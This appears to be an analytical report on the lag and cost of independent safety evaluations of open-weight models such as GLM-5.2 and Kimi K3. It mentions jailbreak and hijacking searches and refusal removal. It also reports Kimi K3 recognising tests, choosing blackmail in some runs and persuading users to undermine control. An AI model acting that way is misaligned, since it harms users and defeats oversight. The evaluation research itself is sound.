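| CAISI (government) | DeepSeek V4 Pro | — | April 2026 | April 2026 | 1 May 2026 | ≤30 |
| UK AISI (government) | DeepSeek V4 Pro | — | April 2026 | — | 16–27 July 2026 | 77–117 |
| Graphistry and Semgrep (security companies) | GLM-5.2 | 13 June 2026? | 16 June 2026 | — | by 25 June 2026 | ≤9 |
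| Irregular (security company) | GLM-5.2 | 13 June 2026? | 16 June 2026 | — | by 16 July 2026 | ≤30 |
| CAISI (government) | GLM-5.2 | 13 June 2026? | 16 June 2026 | finished 8 July 2026 | 17 July 2026 | 31 |
| UK AISI (government) | GLM-5.2 | 13 June 2026? | 16 June 2026 | — | 16–27 July 2026 | 30–41 |
| SaferAI (non-profit) | GLM-5.2 | 13 June 2026? | 16 June 2026 | — | by 4 August 2026 | ≤49 |
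| Japan's AI Safety Institute (government) | GLM-5.2 | 13 June 2026? | 16 June 2026 | — | 2 October 2026 | 108 |
| UK AISI and CAISI (government) | Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 27 July 2026 | 16–23 July 2026 | 23 July 2026 | −4 |
| Agarwal (individual) | Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 27 July 2026 | some on 6 and 8 August 2026 | 10 August 2026 | 14 |
| CAISI (government) | GLM-5.3 | 14 August 2026 | 25 August 2026 | — | 17 September 2026 | 23 |
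| Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic (rival developer) | GLM-5.3 | 14 August 2026 | 25 August 2026 | — | 29 September 2026 | 35 |
| Epoch AI (non-profit) | GLM-5.3 | 14 August 2026 | 25 August 2026 | — | October 2026 | 37–67 |
| Irregular (security company) | GLM-5.3 | 14 August 2026 | 25 August 2026 | — | late October 2026 | about 60 |
| Japan's AI Safety Institute (government) | GLM-5.3 | 14 August 2026 | 25 August 2026 | — | 30 October 2026 | 66 |

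Fifteen of the rows cover models released in 2026. In seven, the results came out within 31 days of the weights, and in at least three they took more than two months. So independent results for the models that evaluators follow most closely do not generally arrive months late, though some do.

The type of evaluator explains little of the difference between lags. Government institutes had both the shortest and the longest lags of 2026. CAISI published its results on GLM-5.2 77 days before its Japanese counterpart did, and its results on GLM-5.3 43 days before. Irregular took at most 30 days for GLM-5.2 but about twice as long for GLM-5.3. Agarwal, working alone, took 14 days.

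CAISI seems to have become faster. Its results appeared 36 days after release for Kimi K2 Thinking in 2025, 31 days for GLM-5.2 and 23 days for GLM-5.3. But the GLM-5.3 assessment covered only cyber capabilities, so its narrower scope may explain part of the improvement.

### Does a deeper test take longer?

The fastest government result was also among the most limited. UK AISI and CAISI ran a selective set of tests on Kimi K3 and called the results preliminary. They estimated its overall cyber capability from a single benchmark of 41 tasks. This estimate has a wider margin of error than the other models' scores, which came from more tasks in more areas. The institutes also gave K3 ten attempts at one simulated attack on a company network.

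CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 was much broader than the K3 assessment, with nine capability benchmarks plus tests of agent hijacking and refusals. The gap between release and publication was also 35 days longer. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI again used nine capability benchmarks but reported nothing on hijacking or refusals. It published that assessment at most 30 days after the model's release, and perhaps only about a week after if the model came out late in April.

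NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from September 2025, describes a still larger evaluation, which compared three DeepSeek models with four US models on 19 benchmarks. The report came one to two months after V3.1 but about eight months after R1, the model that first made DeepSeek widely popular.

CAISI's broader tests tended to take longer, but the results of a narrow test can also come late. Japan's institute tested GLM-5.3 on one benchmark of 41 tasks, with in principle one attempt at each, and published 66 days after release. The recorded running time was about 74 hours, so most of the delay must have come from something other than running the final test. CAISI gave the model three attempts at each task of the same benchmark and published six weeks earlier than Japan's institute.

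Agarwal covered many subjects in two weeks, but not in depth. The model received single prompts, had no tools, and ran on the hosting services' default settings. Moonshot had only four days, from 6 August, to respond before the findings became public.

Giving a single lag per model also hides what each report left out. When Kimi K3's weights were released, the public already had government results on cyberattacks but, as Agarwal points out, no comparable audit of how the model was inclined to behave. For GLM-5.2, Graphistry and Semgrep had results by day 9, but these were of little use to someone worried about hijacked email assistants. CAISI's results on hijacking and refusals came only on day 31.

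CAISI's 31 days also apply only to GLM-5.2 as Z.ai published it, not to copies with the refusals removed. Dombrowski and colleagues tested such copies of other models, and their results have one of the longest lags in the table. One study is not enough to show whether the extra work caused the delay.

### Evaluations that never appeared

The table is a selection, and it favours well-known models. GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 account for 11 of its 18 rows. It also covers only published evaluations, so it omits projects that testers abandoned, results they kept private, and the many models that nobody tests.

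A median lag calculated from the table would be misleading because it would leave out models that have no published report. Suppose that ten models come out on the same day, and evaluators publish reports on four of them after 20, 25, 35 and 40 days but never report on the other six. The median lag would be 30 days, even though most of the models have no report.

Lags also look shorter for recent models because their late evaluations have not had time to appear, which explains part of the apparent improvement between 2025 and 2026. A report on GLM-5.3 with a lag of 100 days could not come out before 3 December 2026, while late reports on DeepSeek R1 have had since January 2025 to appear.

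### How far a model has spread by then

The lag matters more for a model that spreads quickly. CAISI's report on Kimi K2 Thinking, published 36 days after the model's release, compared its downloads with those of other models. A month after release, Kimi K2 Thinking had only 10% as many Hugging Face downloads as DeepSeek R1 had at the same age, and less than 5% as many as OpenAI's gpt-oss. An equally late report on gpt-oss would therefore have come after far more Hugging Face downloads.

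As a rough check, Lambert and Brand count 385,000 downloads of Kimi K2 Thinking in its first 30 days and 2.7 million of gpt-oss-120b, a ratio of 14%, well above CAISI's figure. CAISI probably also counted the smaller gpt-oss-20b, which had 68.3 million downloads by 23 May 2026, against 37.8 million for gpt-oss-120b.

A model can be downloaded many times before the first government report on it appears. On 2 September, eight days after the release of GLM-5.3's weights, noze found 94,403 downloads of the main model and 441,348 of GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version. CAISI published its assessment 15 days later. DeepSeek downloads grew by more than 1,000% between January 2025 and CAISI's report that September, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study*.

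All these numbers are poor estimates of how many people have a model. Lambert and Brand count every request for a model file on Hugging Face as a download, including requests from scripts. Software that fetches a model afresh for each automated test can add hundreds of downloads for one user, and bots add more. Automated tests especially inflate the figures for small models, because programmers like to use them in tests.

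Other uses leave hardly any trace. A company can download a model once and serve it to thousands of people from its own servers. Cloud services also store copies. Some users get their models from other sites, such as ModelScope, and others download versions compressed by third parties, which Hugging Face lists separately. By 2 September, compressed copies of GLM-5.3 from one such third party, Unsloth, had 74,544 downloads, which the official model's count excludes.

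People who use an open-weight model through a hosting service don't download it. OpenRouter, which passes requests to many hosted models, handled 97.5 million queries to DeepSeek V3.1 within four weeks of its release, TechRepublic reports. Lambert and Brand report that Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, released in December 2025, accounted for 27.2% of the text that OpenRouter processed with leading open models by January, without a matching rise in downloads. They still find that downloads correlate strongly with other measures of use, so download counts are more reliable for comparing models than for counting users.

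### An illustration of exposure

A simple formula can turn a lag into an estimate of how many downloads came too early for the report. It assumes that interest is highest on the first day and then falls at a steady pace. If the download rate starts at r per day and halves every h days, the rate on day t is

r × 2^(−t/h)

Adding up the downloads until the report appears, and dividing by all the downloads the model will ever get, removes r from the result. For a lag of L days this leaves

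share of downloads before the report = 1 − 2^(−L/h)

If h = 30, for example, the download rate halves every month. A report published before the weights is in time for every download. One published 14 days after release comes too late for about 28% of all downloads, rising to 75% after 60 days and about 94% after 120 days. For CAISI's lags of 23 days on GLM-5.3 and 31 days on GLM-5.2, the formula gives 41% and 51%.

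This assumption can be checked against real download counts. If the download rate halves every 30 days, a model should get half as many downloads in its second month as in its first, and a quarter as many in its third. Lambert and Brand give cumulative totals at 30, 60 and 90 days for eight models with more than 100 billion parameters. Subtracting each total from the next gives the monthly figures below, in thousands and subject to rounding.

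| Model | Days 1–30 | Days 31–60 | Days 61–90 | Share of 90-day downloads made by day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula with h = 30, for every 100 in the first month | 100 | 50 | 25 | 57% |
| MiniMax M2.1 | 246 | 77 | 49 | 66% |
| GLM-5 | 4,400 | 2,200 | 1,500 | 54% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 385 | 347 | 370 | 35% |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 2,200 | 2,000 | 2,200 | 34% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2,700 | 3,800 | 3,800 | 26% |
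| GLM 4.7 | 144 | 347 | 194 | 21% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 114 | 225 | 309 | 18% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1,400 | 4,200 | 4,800 | 13% |

Only GLM-5's downloads come close to fitting the formula, and even they don't fit in the early weeks. The formula predicts a download rate that falls throughout, but GLM-5 had 759,000 downloads by day 14 and gained about 3.6 million more in the next 16 days. MiniMax M2.1's downloads declined faster than the formula predicts. Downloads of the other six models declined little or not at all in their second month, and four of those models got more downloads than in their first.

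A straight line fits the downloads of gpt-oss-120b far better. From day 14 to day 180, the model gained about 125,000 downloads a day on average, with little change from month to month. At that pace it had about 14 million by day 120. The total was 37.8 million by 23 May 2026, so a report published on day 120 would have come too late for at most 37% of the downloads, compared with 94% in the illustration.

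Kimi K2 Thinking is the only model in this group with an evaluation date in the table of lags. It had about 450,000 downloads when CAISI's report came out on day 36, based on linear interpolation between its totals on days 30 and 60. By day 180 it had 1.4 million, so about a third of those downloads came before the report, compared with the 57% given by the formula.

DeepSeek V3.2 is the most extreme case. It had 648,000 downloads after 90 days and 16 million by 23 May 2026, when it was less than 180 days old. About 96% of those 16 million downloads came after day 90. A surge this late might come from a few automated systems rather than from new users.

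The same doubt applies to the steady download figures for gpt-oss-120b. If automated systems keep fetching a model that their owners already have, downloads can stay steady while the number of new users falls. The halving formula might therefore describe new users better than downloads, but download counts aren't enough to test this. On the available data, a report that takes a month or two still appears before most of the downloads of many large models. By then, however, most of the people who will ever use those models may already have them, and a determined attacker can download a copy on the first day.

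## What takes the time?

An appendix to CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 describes the set-up in enough detail to follow most of the work. It does not break down the testing time of at most 22 days by step, and it omits some steps, such as testing a modified version. The evidence for those omitted steps comes from other evaluators. A dash in the table marks a step without a published figure.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | Known times | Can it be ready before release? |
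|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the model and the risks | News of releases, the evaluator's remit | A list of questions to answer | — | Yes, except for surprise releases |
| Getting the model to run | Weights, servers, the developer's settings | A copy that performs as it should | — | Servers only |
| Adapting test software | Existing tests, the model's input format | Tests that run on this model | — | Mostly |
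| Elicitation and test runs | Prompts, tools, repeated attempts | Scores near the model's best | About 74 hours of running time for 41 tasks (Japan's AI Safety Institute) | Methods, but not results |
| Testing a modified version | Training tasks, processors | Scores for a copy without safeguards | OpenAI considered only extra work that fitted into 14 business days (METR) | Training tasks |
| Running baseline models | Other models, ideally unfiltered | Scores for comparison | — | Almost entirely |
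| Grading and checking the graders | Replies, marking rules, a sample marked by hand | Scores with a known error | — | Marking rules |
| Expert review | Biological and chemical replies | A judgement of whether they are correct | — | Recruiting the experts |
| Deciding what is too hazardous to print | A draft, outside advisers | A text that is safe to publish | — | Rules and advisers |
| Notifying the developer | Findings | Corrections or a reply | Four days (Agarwal) | Contacts and a deadline |
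| Writing and publication | Results | A public report | Nine days after completion (CAISI) | A template |

### Getting the model to run

How long an audit takes depends more on which risks it covers than on which model it tests. Cyber tests can run unattended because software can check whether an attack on a browser worked, but an expert may have to read an answer about biology. AISI has tracked the cyber capabilities of leading models since 2023, so it runs new models through existing tests.

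After downloading a model, evaluators still have to set it up correctly. CAISI put the compressed version of GLM-5.2, which stores each weight in 8 bits instead of 16, on cloud servers with three types of Nvidia processor. It then used Z.ai's recommended settings, including those for how much text the model can take in, how random its word choice is and how much it reasons before answering. A mistake in any of these can lower the scores without producing an error message.

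CAISI reproduced two of Z.ai's own results to catch such mistakes. This check could miss a fault that appears only in long tasks with tools. It is quick, but nobody can do it until the weights are released.

Small details of the test setup can change the results a great deal. For the mathematics benchmarks, CAISI used a short prompt from Z.ai with instructions to give an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score. The prompt contains no mathematics, but GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower without it. The five models CAISI compared were within four points of one another on each of the three benchmarks, so leaving out the prompt would have put GLM-5.2 clearly last on all three if the other models' scores had stayed the same.

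Tests of agents also need software that passes the model's commands to a computer and returns the output. CAISI rewrote ExploitBench, the browser-attack benchmark, to run in its usual framework, and could then reuse it for Kimi K3. This software also affects the scores. CAISI warns that its results on a well-known coding benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in prompts, software and the amount of text it allows the model. CAISI's own figures for a model can also differ between reports. It gave GLM-5.2 21.4% on ExploitBench in July, but UK AISI and CAISI reported 24% for the same model in their Kimi K3 assessment.

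Hosted access removes some of this work but causes other problems. When the two institutes tested Kimi K3 before its weights were public, the way Moonshot hosted it limited them to a selective set of tests.

### How hard to try

Elicitation has no natural end, because a tester can always try another prompt or give the model more attempts. Evaluators usually set a limit in tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes. AISI allowed five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and ten runs through a simulated company network, with up to 100 million tokens per run. The most a model could use was 875 million tokens on the short tasks and a billion on the network.

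To check whether the smaller limit had distorted its comparison, AISI repeated the short tasks, using its full set of 96 and allowing 50 million tokens for each. Each open-weight model still matched the same closed models. The smaller limit was therefore enough to measure how far open models trail closed ones, though it would not be enough to find the most that GLM-5.2 can do.

Attacks on a model's own defences need similar effort. CAISI used a program that writes hijacking attacks, tries them on the model and searches for stronger ones, and ran the search five separate times. The program can be ready before release, but the search can't start until the model is available. People can also do this work quickly. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that Britain's AISI needed six hours of expert work to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a closed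 model. OpenAI then said it had fixed the problem, but AISI could not properly test the final configuration. Testers of an open-weight model don't have this difficulty because they have the final file.

### Two configurations of Kimi K3

Agarwal's audit of Kimi K3 also measured how often the model would try to talk a user into something harmful. The results differed between Moonshot's service (reasoning on, filter active) and Together (reasoning off, no filter) even more than they did for blackmail and honesty. On topics that involved undermining control, K3 tried to persuade the user in 7% of cases through Moonshot and 95% through Together. For aims that are harmful beyond dispute, the figures were 0% and 58%. Someone who had tested only Moonshot's service might have reported that K3 hardly ever attempts harmful persuasion.

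The results also depended on the scenario. In two other staged scenarios, with 100 runs each, K3 never leaked secrets or let anyone die, even when accessed through Together.

Agarwal treats the Moonshot results as a lower bound on misbehaviour and doesn't claim that the Together results are an upper bound, because turning off reasoning might also hide some of it. Separating the effects of reasoning, filter and hosting company would mean testing every combination, which takes much longer. With k settings that can each take two values, there are

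number of configurations = 2^k

so two settings need four complete test runs and five need 32. A tester who runs the weights on private servers can at least leave the company's filter out and switch reasoning on and off by itself. For the question of misuse, that pair of runs is the more useful one, since an attacker can do the same.

### Testing a modified version

To test a model, a tester can remove its refusals, which takes little effort, or also train it to be better at causing harm. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI did the second with gpt-oss, trying to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, the researchers collected tasks related to creating a threat and trained the model on them with web browsing, using reinforcement learning, a method that rewards successful attempts.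 For cybersecurity, they trained it to solve hacking exercises by writing and running code. They then compared its results with those of other open and closed models.

Testing a retrained copy of a model takes longer than testing the released file because the tester has to finish the training before running the capability tests. Casper and colleagues write that enough retraining on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. A test can therefore show only what someone achieved with a certain amount of data and computing power, not that the model is safe from modification. A tester who doesn't fix that amount in advance has no obvious point at which to stop.

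Outside reviewers also need time. OpenAI sent METR and others an early draft with preliminary results so they could comment while the work was under way. An independent evaluator can't retrain a model before it has the weights, but it can collect the training tasks and try the procedure on an older open-weight model.

### The baseline problem

A model's score means little without another model's score to compare it with. The most informative comparison is often with a leading closed model, but that model may refuse to answer the tester's questions, as Claude Opus 4.7 did in the SaferAI test that The Next Web reported.

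Refusals can also produce a figure that looks valid. Agarwal gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the 1,273 biology questions from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, and a filter blocked 757 of them. Claude got 65.1% of the others right. Counting the blocked questions as wrong gives

overall score = share answered × accuracy on those answered = 0.405 × 0.651 ≈ 0.264

With four options per question, guessing would give 25%. A reader who saw only the 26.4% would conclude that Claude knew almost no biology and that Kimi K3, with 88.9%, was far more dangerous. The 65.1% isn't a fair comparison either, because the questions the filter blocked may have been easier or harder for Claude than the rest.

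Government institutes can ask developers to switch the filters off for capability tests, but this means running more tests. CAISI also had to test the closed models with filters on to measure their safeguards. The models' trained-in refusals remained active with filters on or off. A tester without such access can use open-weight baselines, which have no company filter when the tester runs them. These models can refuse tasks too. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused some of AISI's tasks, mostly in reverse engineering, though a few repeat attempts got past the refusals.

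A second weakness of closed baselines is that a company can change a hosted model without renaming it or announcing the change. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) calls this the versioning problem. On a test of recognising prime numbers, the scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 differed by up to 60% between the March and June 2023 versions. Companies also put hidden instructions in front of the user's text. Michaelov and colleagues conclude that closed models are suitable for comparisons only in principle.

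Safety evaluators can't fully follow that advice, since the public wants to know how an open model compares with the closed ones on sale. But they can prepare an open-weight baseline in advance by testing it once, keeping the file and reusing the score as long as the set-up stays the same. For a closed model they may need to repeat the test, as Agarwal did by running all the comparison models in the same week.

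New tests make models harder to compare because older models have no scores on them. CAISI had no ExploitBench result for DeepSeek V4 Pro, and estimated its score on another cyber benchmark from a subset of the tasks. AISI avoided this by using only the 70 of its 96 tasks that earlier models had also done, but this leaves out newer tasks.

### Grading the answers

A program can mark multiple-choice answers instantly. For longer replies, evaluators usually have another language model do the grading, and then someone has to check whether its grades are correct.

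To check two AI graders, Agarwal read 100 of Kimi K3's replies without seeing the graders' verdicts and found that every reply stated explicitly that K3 was being tested. GPT-5.4 had flagged 93 of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had flagged 73. Agarwal attributes the misses to the software, which cut off the text after 6,000 characters, so some of the statements never reached the graders. Without this check, the figure would have been 69%, the share that both graders flagged, instead of 100%.

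The check could reveal statements that the graders missed, but not cases where they reported one that wasn't there, because K3 had recognised the test in all 100 replies. To measure these false alarms, Agarwal would have needed replies from a model that didn't notice the test. GPT-4o, one of the comparison models, apparently never noticed it, so its replies would have worked.

Marking whether an answer is correct is harder than marking whether the model gave one. CAISI's biology test measures whether GLM-5.2 complied and how much relevant detail it gave, but not accuracy. An answer that would fail in the laboratory scores the same as an equally detailed one that would work. Leaving out accuracy makes the test fast and easy to automate, and the results are still enough to compare how readily models answer. Evaluators need people with the right training to read the answers and judge whether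 they are dangerous.

### Review, notice and publication

The questions and best answers from biology and chemistry tests can be hazardous to publish, though scores rarely are, and CAISI keeps its biology questions private. An evaluator that decides in advance to publish only scores has less to review than one that wants to show examples.

The developer should also have a chance to point out errors. Moonshot had not replied when Agarwal published, and Agarwal promised to append any response. Publishing first and correcting later shortens the wait, but only if people notice the corrections. UK AISI and CAISI also published preliminary results for Kimi K3, then updated the page on 12 August.

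Rushed writing can lead to errors. Agarwal's appendix describes the 22% to 26% range for blackmail as the difference between the two configurations, but the main text gives both figures as results for Together under two grading methods. A second reader would probably have caught the discrepancy.

### A trial with people

Automated tests can finish in days, as they did for Kimi K3. Finding out whether a model helps a real person do something takes much longer.

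Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public trial of this kind in a biology laboratory, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks' practical experience of the main techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to have access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters off, and the other 76 to have the internet without language models. Everyone first received four hours of training in using such models.

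From 26 June to 22 August 2025, the participants worked alone in the laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Their five tasks resembled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. They received safety training but no instructions for the experiments, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

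The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference is not statistically significant. The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with the models having greatly reduced the success rate or more than doubled it.

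So few people finished that the trial had little power to detect an effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. They estimate that, at the rate they observed, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The group with models did somewhat better on measures of partial progress. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of that group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The group with models also succeeded about six days sooner. More of its members reached each of 21 intermediate steps, out of 22 that the researchers tracked across four of the tasks. In an analysis added afterwards, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks and estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a wide plausible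 range of 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit seems likely, but the trial does not establish it.

A question set couldn't have shown where the models failed to help. Experts write such questions and know what a good answer looks like, but a novice has to work out what to ask, notice when the reply is wrong and carry out the work by hand. In the DNA task, the models often suggested wrong sequences and materials. Participants with models ordered their first materials sooner, but were about as likely as the others to order the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, and people who used the models more did not do better at growing cells.

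A model that scores high on a question set could still be dangerous. The trial tested novices, and an expert might get more out of the same answers. Hong and colleagues also warn against treating their result as a worst case, since models and people's skill in using them keep improving. But the trial supplied a working laboratory and split the work into separate tasks, and a real attacker would have to organise all of this alone.

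The paper is dated 18 February 2026, 180 days after the last session. Participants got access to GPT-5 on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, while the trial was still running, and GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 had come out by the time of the paper. A trial of an open-weight model could keep the same version throughout, but it still couldn't deliver results within weeks of a release. Such trials are therefore more useful for learning how far question scores overstate practical help than for judging each new model.

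### Which delays could be shorter?

Some of the waiting in Hong and colleagues' trial was unavoidable. Participants had to keep cells alive through three rounds of growth, and planning could not make the cells divide faster. Blinding the judges to the groups also took extra staff and a system of coded samples, but without it the judges' expectations could have influenced the results.

Much of the rest of the time goes to arrangements that don't depend on the particular model. An ethics committee approved the trial, and a board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security advised on the design and authorised publication. Two of the funders each had a representative on that board. One was the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, so the board was not fully independent of the industry. A permanent board and an approved standard protocol would save the next team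 from repeating these steps. Agreements for unfiltered access to closed models, reserved servers and rules on what to publish could also be set up in advance. An evaluator who starts arranging these things on release day adds weeks of delay without making the results more accurate.

Readers often can't tell from published dates which kind of delay occurred. Japan's institute may have spent most of its 66 days on GLM-5.3 checking the results carefully, or it may have started late. Hong and colleagues wrote their analysis code before learning who was in which group, so the count of four against five must have been available early in the 180 days. The extra analyses and the safety review explain part of the rest, but probably not all of it.

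Evaluators can also prepare only so much in advance, because models can learn to recognise old tests. Of the 100 Kimi K3 replies that Agarwal read, 53 named Anthropic, whose researchers had published the blackmail scenario, and 42 quoted the name of the test. Recognition didn't reliably prevent misbehaviour. When K3 was run through Together, it described the blackmail scenario as a test in 91% of runs and still chose blackmail in about a quarter. But testers can't tell how it would have acted if it hadn't recognised the test. Evaluators therefore have to keep writing new scenarios and keep them private, even if this takes longer than reusing published ones.

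## What does an audit cost, and why is it hard to organise?

A small cyber evaluation of a very large open-weight model costs roughly $11,000, and a broad one about $270,000. These estimates combine published prices for computing with assumed hourly rates for people. They come from a simple sum:

cost = tasks × attempts × tokens per attempt × price per token
+ hardware hours × hourly rate
+ expert hours × hourly rate
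+ staff hours × hourly rate

Testers pay for computing either by the token, through a company that hosts the model, or by the hour, on rented servers where they run the weights themselves. The per-token price already covers the hardware, so a cost estimate that includes both charges for the same run counts the computing twice.

### The price of one attempt

According to SemiAnalysis, Moonshot charges $3.00 per million tokens of new input for Kimi K3, $0.30 per million of cached input (text the service has already processed) and $15.00 per million of output. The cost of cached input adds up despite its low price, because an agent sends the whole conversation back to the model at every turn.

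Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks models, found that K3 wrote an average of 120,000 tokens over 83 turns for each task in one of its agent tests. Suppose that the files and command results K3 read were as long as its own output. The conversation would then grow to 240,000 tokens, with an average length of 120,000, and one attempt would cost

output: 0.12 million × $15 = $1.80
new input: 0.12 million × $3 = $0.36
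re-reading: 83 turns × 0.12 million × $0.30 = $2.99
total = $5.15

More than half of the money goes on re-reading text from earlier turns. This cost grows with the square of the number of turns, because each turn adds text that all later turns have to include. At the same pace, an attempt by K3 that used all 300 messages CAISI allows per ExploitBench task would cost about $47, nine times as much as an 83-turn attempt.

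Single questions are far cheaper. Asking K3 the 1,273 biology questions in the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy would cost about $20, assuming 300 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens per question. This helps explain how Agarwal, working alone, could cover so many subjects with single prompts.

### Two budgets

The small evaluation in the table consists of 41 hacking tasks, the same number as in ExploitBench, with three attempts at each. It covers K3 and one closed baseline model. The large one adds two more of the benchmarks that CAISI used for GLM-5.2, with 285 hacking puzzles and 489 software repairs. It allows five attempts at each task, covers two closed baselines, and includes a week's server rental for a modified version of K3.

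CAISI capped each hacking puzzle at a million "weighted tokens" and each software repair at half a million. An output token counts in full, a new input token counts as 25% of one, and a repeated input token as 2%. K3's prices have nearly the same proportions, since new input costs 20% as much as output and cached input 2%. A million weighted tokens therefore costs at most about $15, the price of a million output tokens.

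| Item | Small evaluation | Large evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens for Kimi K3 | 41 tasks × 3 attempts × $5.15 = $630 | (285 × $15 + 489 × $7.50 + 41 × $47) × 5 attempts = $49,300 |
| Tokens for closed baselines | One model at the same cost: $630 | Two models at the same cost: $98,600 |
| Server for a modified version | None | 168 hours × $64 = $10,750 |
| Expert review | 10 hours × $150 = $1,500 | 100 hours × $150 = $15,000 |
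| Staff | 80 hours × $100 = $8,000 | 960 hours × $100 = $96,000 |
| Total | About $11,000 | About $270,000 |

The hours and pay rates are assumptions. The staff figures are based on one person working for two weeks on the small evaluation and four people working for six weeks on the large one. Staff costs make up nearly 90% of the small budget and about 40% of the large one, so an unpaid volunteer can do the small evaluation for little more than $1,000 but still needs a sponsor for the large one.

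The assumption about baselines is reasonable for some closed models. Artificial Analysis put the cost per task on its general index at $0.94 for K3, $1.04 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and $1.80 for Claude Opus 4.8. If the same ratio held in the audit, choosing Opus 4.8 as one of the two baselines would add about $45,000 to the large budget.

The token figures for the large evaluation are probably too high, because they are calculated as if every attempt used its whole allowance. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a Princeton University project, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 attempts by nine models at nine benchmarks, or $1.84 per attempt. At that rate, the 12,225 attempts in the large budget would cost about $22,500 instead of $148,000. But HAL tested older models, and its benchmarks include many tasks shorter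 than building an attack on a browser.

Neither budget includes a human baseline, which shows how well people do on the same tasks. For RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, METR collected 71 attempts by human experts, each limited to eight hours. That is up to 568 hours, or about $85,000 at the $150 hourly rate. A laboratory trial can cost far more. Hong and colleagues' 153 novices had up to 39 four-hour sessions each, for a maximum of nearly 24,000 hours. At an assumed $20 an hour, paying them would cost up to $480,000, before laboratory expenses.

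How much testing is enough remains unsettled. Mougán, Morlock and colleagues (2026), in *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations*, point out that regulators lack a method for deciding when it is proportionate to require an evaluation. Someone paying for a voluntary audit has the same difficulty choosing between the two budgets.

### Can testers do it for less?

Running each test fewer times saves money, but agents' results vary between runs. On a customer-service benchmark that Hugging Face cites, performance fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when measured by consistency over eight runs. Running everything in HAL eight times would raise the cost from $40,000 to about $320,000.

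Another way to cut the cost of an audit is to use fewer tasks. Researchers have reduced the computing needed for sets of questions by a factor of 100 to 200 and still ranked the models in nearly the same order. For agent benchmarks, the best reduction Hugging Face reports is only a factor of 2 to 3.5. Even that may be too large for a safety test, because a smaller set can preserve the ranking and still leave out the few tasks on which a model does something dangerous.

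Choosing better agent software (the programs that connect a model to its tools) can save more. In a test of web browsing, one combination of model and software cost $1,577 and got 40% of the tasks right, while another cost $171 and got 42%. But testers don't know in advance which software will suit a new model, and finding out takes extra runs.

### Running a model with 2.8 trillion parameters

The size of a model determines how much memory its weights need:

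memory in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Kimi K3 does not fit on a server with eight 141-gigabyte accelerators, which has 1.13 terabytes of memory. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the description published with the weights, lists 2.8 trillion parameters in a four-bit format, which comes to 1.4 terabytes. The files take up 1.56 terabytes according to the cloud company Hyperstack, presumably because Moonshot stores some parts at higher precision. GLM-5.2, with 753 billion parameters at eight bits each, would fit on the same server and leave a third of the memory free.

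K3 uses only 104 billion of its parameters for each token. Most of its weights are in 896 blocks called experts, and the model selects 16 of these blocks for each token. This reduces computation, but the server still has to hold all the experts because the next token may need different ones.

Two such servers together should have enough memory. But when a user on Hugging Face tried this with vLLM, a widely used program for running models, it filled 130 of the 141 gigabytes on each accelerator instead of the expected 98. With four servers, it still used 127 gigabytes per accelerator instead of the expected 49. The user blamed a fault in that version of vLLM. A tester who runs into such a fault pays for the servers while looking for the cause.

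Hyperstack ran K3 on 32 Nvidia H100s, which have 80 gigabytes of memory each. Twenty would have held the files, but the software splits the model's 96 attention heads and the 7,168-number width of its layers evenly among the accelerators, so the number of accelerators must divide both 96 and 7,168. The largest number that does is 32, and the next largest is 16, which would provide too little memory. Hyperstack's set-up cost $64 an hour at the "spot" rate, a discount for spare capacity that the provider can take back. Newer chips have more memory, and another user on Hugging Face lists eight B300s or 16 B200s as sufficient, though in a post that also advertises the user's own guide.

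Renting servers saves money only if the tester keeps them busy. The user who had trouble with vLLM got K3 running without it, at 16.8 tokens per second for a single request. At that speed, an attempt that writes 120,000 tokens takes about two hours. Running the small evaluation's 123 attempts on K3 one after another would take 244 hours and cost about $15,600 at Hyperstack's rate, compared with $630 through Moonshot's service. To match Moonshot's price, the tester would have to run about 25 attempts at once without slowing any of them down. Serving software can process many requests together, but each one usually slows down as more are added.

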